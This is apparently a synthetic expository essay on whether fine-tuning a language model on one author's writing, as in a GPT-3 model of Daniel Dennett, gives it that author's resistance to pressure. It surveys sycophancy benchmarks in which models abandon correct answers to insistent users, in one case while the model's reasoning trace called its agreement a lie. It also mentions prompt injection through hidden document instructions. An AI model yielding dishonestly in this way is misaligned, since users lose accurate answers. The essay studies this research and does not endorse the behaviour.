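# Whether fine-tuning on one person's writing instills that person's resistance to pressure

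## What it means for a model to inherit a person's firmness

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Fine-tuning changes those weights by training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts. If the texts all come from one person, the result is an author-specific model. This is one kind of digital twin, a model set up to answer as a particular real person would. Researchers have built twins of a philosopher, public figures, survey respondents and a volunteer who handed over ten years of private messages. They have mostly studied whether the twin writes like the person and gives the person's answers, and have given far less attention to how it behaves when someone disagrees with it.

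*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned on the works of Daniel Dennett, who held that people can have free will even if prior causes determine every event. Suppose a user asks such a model about free will, and it gives Dennett's view in something close to his prose. The user says three times that this is wrong, without ever giving a reason. The model restates the view after the first denial, but after the third it could either repeat it or concede that free will and determinism probably cannot be reconciled. Dennett defended his view in print for decades, and three bare denials from a stranger would hardly have changed his mind, so a model that had inherited his firmness would repeat the view. The exchange with the user is hypothetical, since the 2023 study asked its model single questions and did not challenge the answers.

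Firmness is how far, and under which kinds of pressure, a person or model keeps a position. Pressure is anything in a conversation meant to change a position, such as a counter-argument, repetition, an appeal to authority, a report of what everyone else thinks or an emotional plea. A model's first reply is enough to judge its style (vocabulary, tone, sentence habits and length) and whether it states a view the person has expressed on a given question, but it gives almost no information about firmness. A model could have Dennett's style and positions and still lack his firmness, because it can imitate his prose just as well when giving up a view as when stating it.

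### Building a twin

Fine-tuning has the model predict each next piece of the person's text and adjusts the weights to make the person's actual words more likely. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory and leaves a full-sized model to store for each person. Most recent twins therefore use low-rank adaptation, a lighter method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold 32,768. On GPT-3, the method can cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

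Prompting and retrieval add text to the model's input without changing its weights, so removing that text restores the original model. In prompting, the builder puts the person's data before the question and asks the model to answer as that person. In retrieval, a search program finds the parts of the person's past text that are relevant to the question and adds only those to the input. Builders can also combine the methods, for instance by giving retrieved messages to a fine-tuned model.

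The choice of method affects which traits carry over. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked seven long-standing friends of their volunteer to rank real and simulated replies. LoRA helped most in everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval and related memory methods helped more with questions about opinions. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) trained a separate LoRA addition for each of 100 public figures and compared it with putting 100 of the person's past interview answers in the prompt. Fine-tuning raised the match to the person's personality profile from 74.8 to 77.8 percent, but it also raised the share of answers that contradicted known facts about the person from 13.8 to 16.6 percent. The fine-tuned models also did better on multiple-choice questions about what the person had said, so the gains were not limited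 to manner. Both studies bear on style and stated positions, but neither tested how the models responded when their answers were challenged.

The method matters for another reason. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that low-rank updates absorb less new material than full fine-tuning and disturb the model's existing behaviour less. Preserving existing behaviour is normally an advantage, but if that behaviour includes a tendency to agree with the user, a LoRA twin will probably keep more of it than a fully fine-tuned one. This is an inference, as the earlier findings were not about yielding.

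### Firmness is not stubbornness

Yielding means giving up a position under pressure, whether or not anyone offered a good reason. A faithful copy of a person should yield when, and only when, that person would, so it shouldn't be scored on how rarely it yields. If the person is open-minded, the copy should change its position when given a good argument. If the person gives way to anyone who sounds confident, the copy should too, even though that would be undesirable in an ordinary assistant.

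A model can match a person's average firmness while yielding too often to one kind of pressure and too rarely to another. For example, a person might keep 90 percent of their positions when someone merely repeats an objection, and 40 percent when someone brings strong new evidence. A model that keeps 65 percent in both cases has the same average but reproduces none of the person's judgement about what deserves a concession. The comparison should therefore use the difference m(p) − h(p) for each kind of pressure p, where h(p) is the share of positions the person keeps and m(p) is the share the model keeps. In this example, the difference is −25 points for repetition and +25 points for evidence.

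### How researchers measure yielding

Most of the available tests come from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy or of its own earlier answer. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DuET-PD, a test for both "gullibility" and "stubbornness". The model first answers a multiple-choice question about professional knowledge or safety. If the answer is right, a scripted user spends three turns arguing for a particular wrong one, to test for gullibility. If it is wrong, the user argues for the right one, to test for stubbornness. The model answers the original question again after each turn, but this check is left out of the conversation so that the model sees no sign of being tested. Every user message asserts an answer, and most add an appeal to evidence, logic, experts, authority or emotion, though in one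 condition the messages add nothing.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in that 2025 study, answered 55.85 percent of the knowledge questions correctly before any persuasion and 27.32 percent of them after three misleading turns, so it abandoned about half of its right answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, abandoned 96.65 percent of its right answers and accepted 98.74 percent of valid corrections, which suggests that the quality of an argument had almost no effect on whether it changed its answer.

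The condition closest to the Dennett exchange is bare assertion, with no argument. Averaged over both kinds of question, it flipped 32 percent of correct answers in GPT-4o and its smaller version, compared with 41 percent for the most effective reasoned appeal. In the seven open models, bare assertion flipped 76 percent, and adding an argument did not raise that figure.

Tan and colleagues also showed that training can easily produce stubbornness that looks like firmness. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of refusing misleading persuasion. On safety questions, the resulting model gave up only 0.67 percent of its correct answers, but it also accepted only 1.22 percent of valid corrections. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that applied only misleading pressure. A second version, trained on examples of both resisting and conceding, gave up 13.98 percent of its correct answers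 and accepted 70.33 percent of corrections. Nancy Chen, one of the researchers, told A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) that the aim is to see whether a model can "hold its ground when it's right, and concede gracefully when it's wrong". A twin needs a different standard, because the right response is whatever the person would have done, and many questions of opinion have no answer key.

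Three turns is also a short argument. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced measures of the turn at which a model first flips and how often it flips. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended that approach to 25 turns and newer models. In *SPINE*, a second language model plays a confidently mistaken user and fits each new challenge to the last reply. Half of the 200 opening questions contain a false factual assumption, and half contain a stereotype. A model collapses when it asserts the user's false claim in its own voice, without conditions, so partial concessions do not count.

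| Model | False assumption, by turn 5 | by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The table gives the share of questions on which each model had collapsed. The figures for false assumptions include the 2 to 8 percent of questions where the first reply already lacked the correct answer. Because the questions and the simulated user differed, these numbers cannot show whether models have become firmer since GPT-4o. They do show that a twin that holds its position for five turns may still collapse within twenty-five.

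In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars electromagnetically and maintained this for eleven turns, then agreed with the user that the road contains weight sensors. Its reasoning trace, the working text it produced before replying, had described agreement as a lie. Across the models whose traces Tang and colleagues could read, the trace still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the analysed cases where the model gave in. Traces don't reliably show what drives a reply, but the result is consistent with the idea that a model can retain a position after losing the firmness to defend it.

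The user in SPINE must bring a new argument every turn, so the test provides little evidence about how models respond to bare repetition. How much a model yields also depends heavily on the source of the pressure. DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate by turn 5 fell from 50 to 20 percent when a fixed script replaced the adaptive user.

Even the ranking of tactics does not transfer well. Emotional appeals were the weakest of the elaborated appeals in DuET-PD, but in SPINE, models weakened their position on 44.3 percent of the turns that used emotion, against 20.0 percent of those that used logic. The simulated user chose its own tactics, though, and may have used emotion more when the model was already weakening. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) compared tactics on the same questions and found that "Are you sure?" worked better than emotion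 on a small Qwen model but worse on a small Llama model.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, once with the user's challenge and once with that line deleted. Only the difference between the two counts as an effect of pressure, because models sometimes change an answer when simply asked again. The ranking of the models when users asserted the opposite verdict on a moral question was almost unrelated to the ranking when users just disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 percentage points under a fairly confident contrary opinion and by 4.7 under a mild challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved more under the challenge, 21.7 points against 13.1. Effects were also about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own repeated answers were split than on those where they all agreed. A single firmness score for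 a twin would hide these differences between kinds of pressure and between questions.

### The starting model and the need for a matched comparison

None of the models in these tests was a twin of a particular person, yet they already differ widely in how often they yield. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports baseline sycophancy rates from 0.12 to 1.00 across thirteen open models, before any effect of the personalities the researchers assigned. A twin built from one of these models starts with that model's tendency to yield.

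Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that most of the 30 open models they tested yielded to users before the late stage of training that turns a text predictor into a helpful conversational assistant. Fine-tuning a version from before that stage therefore may not avoid the habit, although it is commonly assumed to begin there. The study covered 741 snapshots from the models' training. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict on a short moral story themselves, so that every snapshot started from the same answer, and then added a user's contrary opinion, a bare challenge or a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra chance of flipping under a contrary opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, once the training before the assistant stage began to include examples of instructions. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until the assistant stage.

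Later training changed which questions a model gives way on. In predicting where the finished Tülu-3 8B would give way, using a snapshot from late in its own assistant training removed 85 percent of the remaining error. Using a different model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19 percent. Two twins of the same person, built on two assistant models that share a base, might therefore give way on different questions for reasons unrelated to the person.

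If the Dennett model keeps its position after the third objection, its firmness may come from the starting model rather than from Dennett's writing. Anthropic's Opus 5 did not shift at all under the opinions and challenges in Huang and Zhang's moral test, and a model like that might stay firm no matter whose books it was fine-tuned on. If the Dennett model gives way instead, it may have kept the starting model's habit of giving way, or Dennett might have given way on that question too. The Dennett model's replies alone can't distinguish these cases. A matched comparison can, by putting the same questions and the same pressure to a person and to the model fine-tuned on that person's writing, with the starting model as a control.

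*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a control can matter, though only for survey answers and twins built by prompting. People and their twins answered the same new studies, and each twin's prompt included that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629, so most of the twins' advantage over random answers did not depend on information about the individual.

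## What training on a person's text can and cannot teach about yielding

A matched comparison can show whether a twin is as firm as the person it was trained on. Whether to expect this depends on what fine-tuning rewards and whether the person's firmness shows in their writing.

### What the objective rewards

Fine-tuning trains the model to give a higher probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in the person's writing. It minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding text) over the corpus. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged, and one it gave 0.9 adds 0.11.

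*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) explains that pretraining on enough representative data brings a model's predictions close to the distribution of what people wrote next. Fine-tuning on one author's corpus trains the model to predict what that author wrote next in the contexts that occur there. Other contexts don't contribute to the training loss, so two sets of weights can have the same loss on Dennett's books and still differ completely in how they continue after a user has typed "that's wrong" for the third time.

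Essays mostly record conclusions and the reasons for them. Essayists do raise objections, but they choose and phrase these themselves and usually dispose of each one within a page or two, so essays show little of how a person responds to a persistent opponent. Interviews, letters and replies to critics show more of this, because somebody else pushes and the person has to respond. For firmness, the share of interviews in Dennett's training corpus therefore matters more than the corpus's total size. If the builder prepares the data by keeping each reply but removing the message that provoked it, the model learns how the person words a reply but very little about what makes them yield.

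### Two authors with the same essays

Suppose two authors have published word-for-word identical essays, but one is firm in argument and the other yields. An ideal reader, who draws exactly the conclusions the evidence supports, has to judge which of them wrote a given copy. The reader starts with a probability of 0.2 that it was the firm author, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the firm author produced it divided by its probability if the yielding author did. Both would have written exactly these essays, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.2, no matter how many more pages that both would have written the reader sees.

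Now the reader obtains ten recorded exchanges in which a critic challenges the author, each twice as probable if the author is the firm one. The odds become 0.25 × 2¹⁰ = 256, a probability of about 0.996. Two exchanges would have made the odds even, and five would have raised the probability to 0.89.

The multiplication is valid only if the exchanges are independent. Ten rounds with one critic on one question may provide little more evidence than one round, and ten courteous interviews are weak evidence about how the author handles bullying.

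In a real model, the starting value of 0.2 corresponds to the model's behavior before fine-tuning. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) note in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that where personal data are missing, a twin either fails to answer meaningfully or falls back on its base model's generic knowledge. They are discussing facts and preferences, but the same should hold for yielding. If the corpus never shows the person being challenged, the twin will probably respond to challenges much as the model did before fine-tuning.

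The example also assumes that firmness leaves no trace in an essay, which is probably too strict. People who rarely back down may write "clearly" where others write "perhaps". If a confident phrase is only 1.1 times as probable from the firm author, fifty independent instances would multiply the odds by about 117 and raise the probability that the author is firm from 0.2 to 0.97. But if all fifty come from a single habit of style, they count as roughly one instance, and the probability only rises to 0.22. Such a habit can also come from an editor's preferences or the conventions of a discipline.

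Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, tested how much of a person's character a model can recover from their wording, using a small Qwen model with frozen weights. They learned a short numerical code from each person's posts, and an adapter turned that code into 24 vectors placed in front of the prompt. The model then answered interview questions, such as how the person would behave on arriving at a party full of strangers. A scorer trained only on human writing estimated a personality from the answers.

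The scores separated people on the four axes of the Myers-Briggs type indicator with an AUC of 0.782, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal was weak on two corpora labelled with the Big Five traits, with an AUC of 0.588 on one and a correlation of 0.164 on the other. None of these traits is firmness, though agreeableness, one of the Big Five, is probably the closest. Cho and Cheong also trained on texts cut to 160 tokens, which leaves little room for an argument to develop. So wording carries some information about character, but relying on it to capture firmness would be optimistic.

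### Why fine-tuning is not an ideal reader

Even when the corpus contains the evidence, fine-tuning may not use it as the ideal reader would. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) treats prompting as approximate Bayesian inference, in which a person's data update the model's prior. It treats fine-tuning as fitting the weights to the data, with a penalty for moving them far from their pretrained values. How far a fine-tuned model departs from its pretrained behavior therefore depends on both the strength of the evidence and the size of that penalty.

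The amount of relevant text also matters. Ten 300-word exchanges in which the person faces pressure make up 0.3 percent of a million-word corpus, and only a few tokens in them separate "No, and here is why" from "You may be right". An ideal reader would focus on those tokens, but a model that sees the corpus a few times will reduce its loss mainly on the ordinary prose, where there is most loss to reduce.

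*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuned models with an ideal reasoner, a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. A model recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences it doesn't know, sees which flight the user wanted, and repeats this for five rounds. One version of the model was trained on the user's true choices. The other was trained on the program's recommendations, including the wrong ones it made in early rounds, when it had little information. The model trained on true choices matched the program's recommendation 69 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the model trained on the program's recommendations and 33 percent for guessing.

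An author's text resembles the true choices in that it records what the person did, without a graded judgement about what kind of person would do it. The parallel is loose, because the flight models infer from evidence in the prompt, whereas a twin has to learn from its evidence during training. Still, the internal activity of the model trained on true choices held more information about the user's preferences than its recommendations used, which suggests that a twin could encode its author's stubbornness and still concede.

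Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gives another reason for doubt in *Guardian Angels* (2026). He argues that next-token training tends to leave a model with only one way to recall each item it memorises, so it recalls the item only when a later question closely resembles the original. If so, a model fine-tuned on Dennett's reply to a critic might reproduce that reply when a user raises the critic's objection in similar words, but revert to the starting model's habits when the user phrases the objection differently. Branwen recommends training on paraphrases and on questions and answers generated from the text, which give the model more ways to recall the same material.

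Some researchers have proposed that fine-tuning works roughly like Bayesian updating. Each training example raises the weight of hypotheses about the writer that predicted it and lowers the weight of those that didn't. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence. In one of their examples, a coin flip decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and a harmful one that it dislikes. When asked to continue the text from the user's side of the conversation, the model gave the outcome it preferred a probability of 88 percent and the other 1 percent. Over many variants of the test, the pretrained model behind it typically gave each outcome about 50 percent. A revised estimate of how the assistant character talks would not, by itself, explain this difference.

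### Inferring a whole character

The case for transfer needs only a weaker claim, which Marks and colleagues do defend. In pretraining, a model learns to continue the words of many people and fictional characters, and to do that well it has to represent their goals, beliefs and temperaments. Later training selects and refines one such character. They suggest predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that input, and expecting the model to become more like that character in general.

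This explains some otherwise odd results. Researchers trained models to slip insecure code into answers to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people. When the same training examples included an explicit request for insecure code, this wider effect disappeared, presumably because writing bad code on request isn't evidence of bad character. Models trained to use archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

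The most encouraging result for a twin of an essayist may be one about an invented assistant called Pangolin. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. If description alone can change behaviour, a memoir in which an author recounts never conceding to a rival might teach some firmness, even if it reproduces none of their arguments. Answering in German is a much simpler habit than judging which objections deserve a concession. Experiments on warmth and on narrow biographical facts are closer to the case of a twin.

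There is also a plausible mechanism by which training on a person's text could teach a model how readily that person yields. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and points out that inferring it makes the speaker's text easier to predict. The training objective can therefore reward a model for inferring character, even though it only scores tokens. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that occur together in the pretraining data, so a model trained on evidence of one trait might also pick up others. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a direction for sycophancy in models' internal activity, and training data can shift a model either way along it.

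If people who write combative philosophy usually stand their ground, a model fine-tuned on such prose may become firmer, which could improve on an assistant's default. But its firmness would be typical of people who write that way. Because the two authors wrote the same essays, they would get the same twin, and it would be wrong about at least one of them. Persona selection can supply a better starting probability than 0.2, but it can't replace the ten exchanges.

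Fine-tuning on a person's writing may also work less well on the models that builders use. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that assistant training, which aims for a consistent voice and similar answers to the same prompt, removes a pretrained model's flexibility to take on a personality that fits the context. Branwen reports a similar impression from imitations of himself, though this is only one writer's experience. GPT-3 in 2020 seemed to him to understand his writing better than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although far more of his text was available by then.

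A model also may not keep the character that training selected. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the internal activity that corresponds to different characters and identifies a direction that separates the default assistant from the rest. Marks and colleagues report its finding that some kinds of conversation, including emotional ones, make a model drift away from the assistant's region and behave less like an assistant. Developers had put great effort into reinforcing that character, so a persona built from one person's essays may be less stable, though the finding doesn't show which way an argument would push it.

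How much of a model's behaviour the character explains is an open question, and Marks and colleagues set out several possible answers. One is the router view, on which training may add a simple mechanism that selects which character speaks, without changing any of the characters. If so, the Dennett model might answer two objections as Dennett and the third as the agreeable assistant. To a user, Dennett would appear to give way, although the character based on him had conceded nothing.

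The post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that persona selection roughly describes current models and works on them, but calls it incomplete. Its main concern is superintelligence. No text by a benevolent superintelligence exists, so a model trained to that level will have to extrapolate its character, by a process unlike human growth. The same objection applies on a much smaller scale to a twin that meets an argument never considered by the person whose writing it was trained on. That person would have thought about the argument, perhaps for weeks, and might have been persuaded. The twin extrapolates from existing text and may reach a different conclusion.

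### How errors build up over a conversation

The main theoretical case against transfer comes from imitation learning, the study of how to train systems to copy demonstrations. Fine-tuning on a person's text is an instance of its simplest method, behaviour cloning, which trains a system to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how the clone's mistakes can compound. Its actions affect which situations it meets next, so one mistake may take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another.

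If the clone departs from the demonstrator with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1, then the clone's total penalty over T steps provably exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that this bound is tight, so on some problems the excess grows with the square of the number of steps.

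*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives how a clone's errors accumulate over T steps. The clone makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If it gets every step wrong from then on, it makes T−t+1 errors. Summing over t gives an expected total of at most about T²ε, and never more than T. With ε = 0.01, a conversation of 20 replies would contain about 2.0 bad replies on average, and one of 40 would contain about 7.2. If errors didn't spread, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.4.

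For a twin, a step is a reply, and an error is a reply that the person would not have given. The theorem gives an optimistic picture of a twin trained on essays, because ε is the error rate in situations like those in the training data. A hostile user's first challenge takes the twin outside those situations before it has made any mistake. A low loss on the person's prose is therefore almost no evidence of a low error rate when a user challenges the twin.

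Small differences in firmness grow quickly over repeated challenges. Suppose a model keeps its position with probability 0.9 each time a user challenges it, a person does so with probability 0.99, and neither returns to a position after giving it up. The probability of holding through five challenges is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, for the model and 0.95 for the person. A test with a single challenge would show a gap of only nine points, but the gap is 36 points after five challenges and 71 after 25.

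That calculation assumes the same risk at every turn, which isn't quite true of real models. In the 25-turn test by Tang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 had collapsed on 42 percent of the false-assumption questions by turn 5. At a constant risk, it would have collapsed on about 93 percent by turn 25, but it collapsed on 74 percent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the prediction and the result were both 97 percent. Sonnet may have fallen short of the prediction only because the questions it held out on early were easier to defend.

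Holding a position may also make a model more likely to keep holding it. Marks and colleagues observe that a reply that opens with agreement tends to continue in agreement, because the opening is evidence about the character who is speaking. By the same logic, a model would be more likely to stay firm after four firm replies in a transcript, and more likely to concede again after conceding once.

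Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic bound can be improved for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models use. The gap between the model's performance and the demonstrator's grows only in proportion to T if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the model can represent that behaviour exactly, and the model uses the same parameters at every step. In their language generation experiments, performance was largely independent of length, although they call these results more nuanced than those from control tasks and games.

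A person arguing is a harder case. People don't respond identically each time, and Foster and colleagues prove that when a demonstrator's behavior is partly random, quadratic growth in error can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. A model also probably can't represent a person exactly. When a model can't represent its source, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds little hope of an efficient method that avoids error growing with length, at least in the worst case. All these results also assume that the training data show the demonstrator doing the task, but a collection of essays doesn't show its author arguing with anyone for twenty turns.

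Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The clone acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation the clone reached, and the program adds those answers to the training data and retrains the clone. For a twin, this would mean letting people argue with it, then showing the transcripts to the person it imitates and asking what they would have replied at each point. That person would have to be alive and patient enough to answer. The remedy works best when mistakes are recoverable. It would help, for example, if the person's answers showed the twin how to withdraw a mistaken concession, which published essays rarely demonstrate.

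### When the record misreports the person

Even a corpus full of arguments may misrepresent how readily a person yields, because people who are firm in print can give way in conversation. An author answering a critic in a journal has months to prepare and a reputation to protect, but may concede the same point at dinner to keep the peace. Annoni and colleagues make a related point about recording in general, which is that people who know they are being recorded may present a curated version of themselves.

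Selective publication can remove the evidence that distinguishes a firm author from a yielding one. Suppose the firm author holds out in every exchange and the yielding author in half of them, so an exchange in which the author holds out is twice as probable from the firm author. If the yielding author publishes only the exchanges in which they held out, every published exchange from either author will show them holding out. The likelihood ratio then falls from 2 to 1, and after ten exchanges the probability that the author is firm is still 0.2. A model trained on the yielding author's published exchanges could imitate them perfectly and be much firmer than the author.

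Annoni and colleagues ask which version of a person a twin should reflect, because people change over a lifetime and a trained model does not. Such changes also make a twin's firmness harder to judge. If an author held one view for twenty years and then abandoned it, their writing supports both positions, and a twin that switches from one to the other under pressure might be imitating the author's change of mind or merely giving in.

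### A defence against manipulation or a misleading name

Resistance to pressure is a large part of Branwen's case for a twin. His "guardian angel" is a model trained continually on one person's emails, chats and working sessions to emulate that person's values and preferences. It would do much of the person's work and screen incoming messages for scams and propaganda. He argues that hostile instructions hidden in a document can take over an ordinary assistant because it serves whoever is typing. A model with one person's purposes trained into its weights would read such instructions without obeying them, much as a person reads a phishing email. He speculates that such attacks would become "much harder".

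The argument is stronger for one kind of resistance than for another. To ignore a stranger's command to send out passwords, a model mainly needs to recognize whose twin it is and that this person would never want that. To withstand a patient manipulator who argues, flatters and insists, it needs firmness, which copying the person faithfully may not provide. Branwen tells of a great-aunt who no longer trusted herself to handle telephone scams and had her daughter screen her calls. Her daughter's judgement protected her, and a faithful twin of the great-aunt would be as easy to deceive as she feared she was. Branwen does want the twin to produce its person's outputs at higher quality, but making it firmer than that person also makes it less of a copy.

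His proposal relies on questions rather than passive text, which fits the two authors' arithmetic. He expects a dozen well-chosen questions to reveal things about a person's beliefs that millions of additional words might not. The guardian angel would ask its person whenever it was unsure and then train on the answer, as in DAgger. This is a sensible response to compounding error, but *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, even a method that can question the demonstrator does no better than plain cloning. The scheme also depends on the model being unsure at the right moments. If a manipulator has gradually persuaded the twin, it may not be unsure and so may not ask.

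Annoni and colleagues think it is a mistake to call such systems twins. The term comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a model of a physical system, such as an aircraft, that sensor data continually update and that engineers can check against the original. They distinguish three meanings the word could have when applied to a person. The behaviourist meaning requires only that the system's output be recognisable as something the person might plausibly have said. The representational meaning also requires the system to have access to the information that underlies the person's identity, and to have coherent beliefs, values and ways of reacting across every part of life. The phenomenal meaning further requires something like the person's conscious experience. They conclude that current systems are not twins in any of these senses.

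Firmness fits awkwardly into this scheme. The behaviourist reading explicitly does not require a system to give the reply the person would have given in a specific context, on the grounds that people vary too much and that usually nobody could check. A system could therefore qualify by writing in the person's style, even if it gave way to everyone. The representational reading covers firmness as one of the person's patterns of reaction, and firmness is easier to test than most of what that reading requires. The system has to yield about as often as the person does over many occasions, rather than give the exact reply on one, and a matched comparison can measure this while the person is alive.

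Of their arguments, the verdict on the behaviourist reading is the one newer models are most likely to overturn, because the test they cite used GPT-3, and readers could mostly tell its version of Dennett from the real one. Their objection about missing data and their concern about harm should hold up better. They discuss a proposed "psychological twin" that would infer the treatment preferences of patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Suppose such a system correctly reports that a patient would refuse a ventilator, and a distraught relative then argues with it for ten minutes. If it gives way where the patient would not have, its last answer could lead to treatment the patient didn't want, even though its first answer was accurate. People who think of the system as a twin are likely to take the last answer as the patient's own change of heart.

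Both sides regard passively collected text as inadequate, so they agree more about the data than their conclusions suggest. Branwen expects good questions to close most of the gap. To capture firmness, though, the questioning would have to include some pressure. People asked what they would do if someone kept insisting are only describing themselves, and they can be wrong about how easily they give way.

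## Models trained on an author's published works

Work on models trained on an author's published works began with Daniel Dennett. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports the results of fine-tuning GPT-3 on Dennett's writing, which Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, did with David Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby. The researchers put the same questions to the model and to Dennett himself, which most later work on authors has not done. They never challenged the model's answers, so the answers show how settled its positions were without pressure.

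### The Dennett experiment

Dennett gave the researchers all his philosophical work that existed in digital form. They used most of it, 15 books and 269 articles, and removed headers, footnotes and scanning errors. They cut the text into 1,828 segments of at most 2,000 tokens each, about three million tokens in all. In March 2022 they fine-tuned Davinci, the most powerful version of GPT-3 then available, for four passes over the corpus.

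Published interviews supplied 254 of the segments, or 14 percent. A full segment holds about 1,500 words, enough for several questions and answers. However, the researchers had no reason to count how many interviews contained a real disagreement.

Every training example paired an empty prompt with one passage, so the model learned to produce Dennett's prose without any preceding text. In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?* (2022), Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel report that they also tried using each passage as the prompt for the next on Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. The results were not appreciably better, so they kept the empty prompts. They were judging the quality of single answers, and the alternative might still have affected how the model replied to an objection.

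The same team had earlier trained pilot models on Kant's works in English translation and on Schwitzgebel's blog, which contains more than a million words. They used the Kant model mainly to work out the training settings. The blog model could keep to one philosophical theme for several hundred words, and its output resembled an extended argument at first glance. The team assessed both models informally and did not argue with either model.

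For the main test, Dennett wrote answers of 40 to 122 words to ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. The researchers then gave the model each question as an interview, with Dennett's name as the cue to reply. For each question, they kept the first four answers that were long enough, excluding one answer that described Dennett in the third person and another that was potentially offensive. They never chose answers for quality, although one question took 16 attempts to yield four usable answers and another took 22.

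Participants saw Dennett's answer alongside four from the model and guessed which was his. They also rated each answer from 1, "not at all like what Dennett might say", to 5, "exactly like" it. Ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, instead rated how much each answer resembled a real human philosopher's.

| Group | Picked Dennett's answer | Rating of Dennett's answers | Rating of the model's answers |
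|---|---|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| 302 readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| 98 ordinary participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Random guessing would score 20 percent, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80. Some of the experts' success came from a superficial clue. They did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, at 80 and 76 percent, where Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry" and the model mostly used surnames.

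The model could mislead an expert if just one of its four answers looked more like Dennett than Dennett's own did, so the 51 percent depends heavily on its best answers. The average rating of 2.34 describes its typical answer, which experts placed nearer to "a little like" Dennett than to "somewhat like" him. A user in a conversation gets one reply at a time, so the typical answer is the better guide. Dennett's verdict, in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, fits both figures. He thought most of the answers were "pretty good" and a few were "nonsense", and said he would sign on to some of the best.

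The model wrote each answer from scratch instead of reciting its training corpus, so the position it expressed could differ from one answer to the next. A plagiarism checker matched none of its answers to the corpus, and a search for shared runs of six or more words found only 21 in 3,240 words of output, mostly stock phrases of academic philosophy.

### Positions that varied before anyone objected

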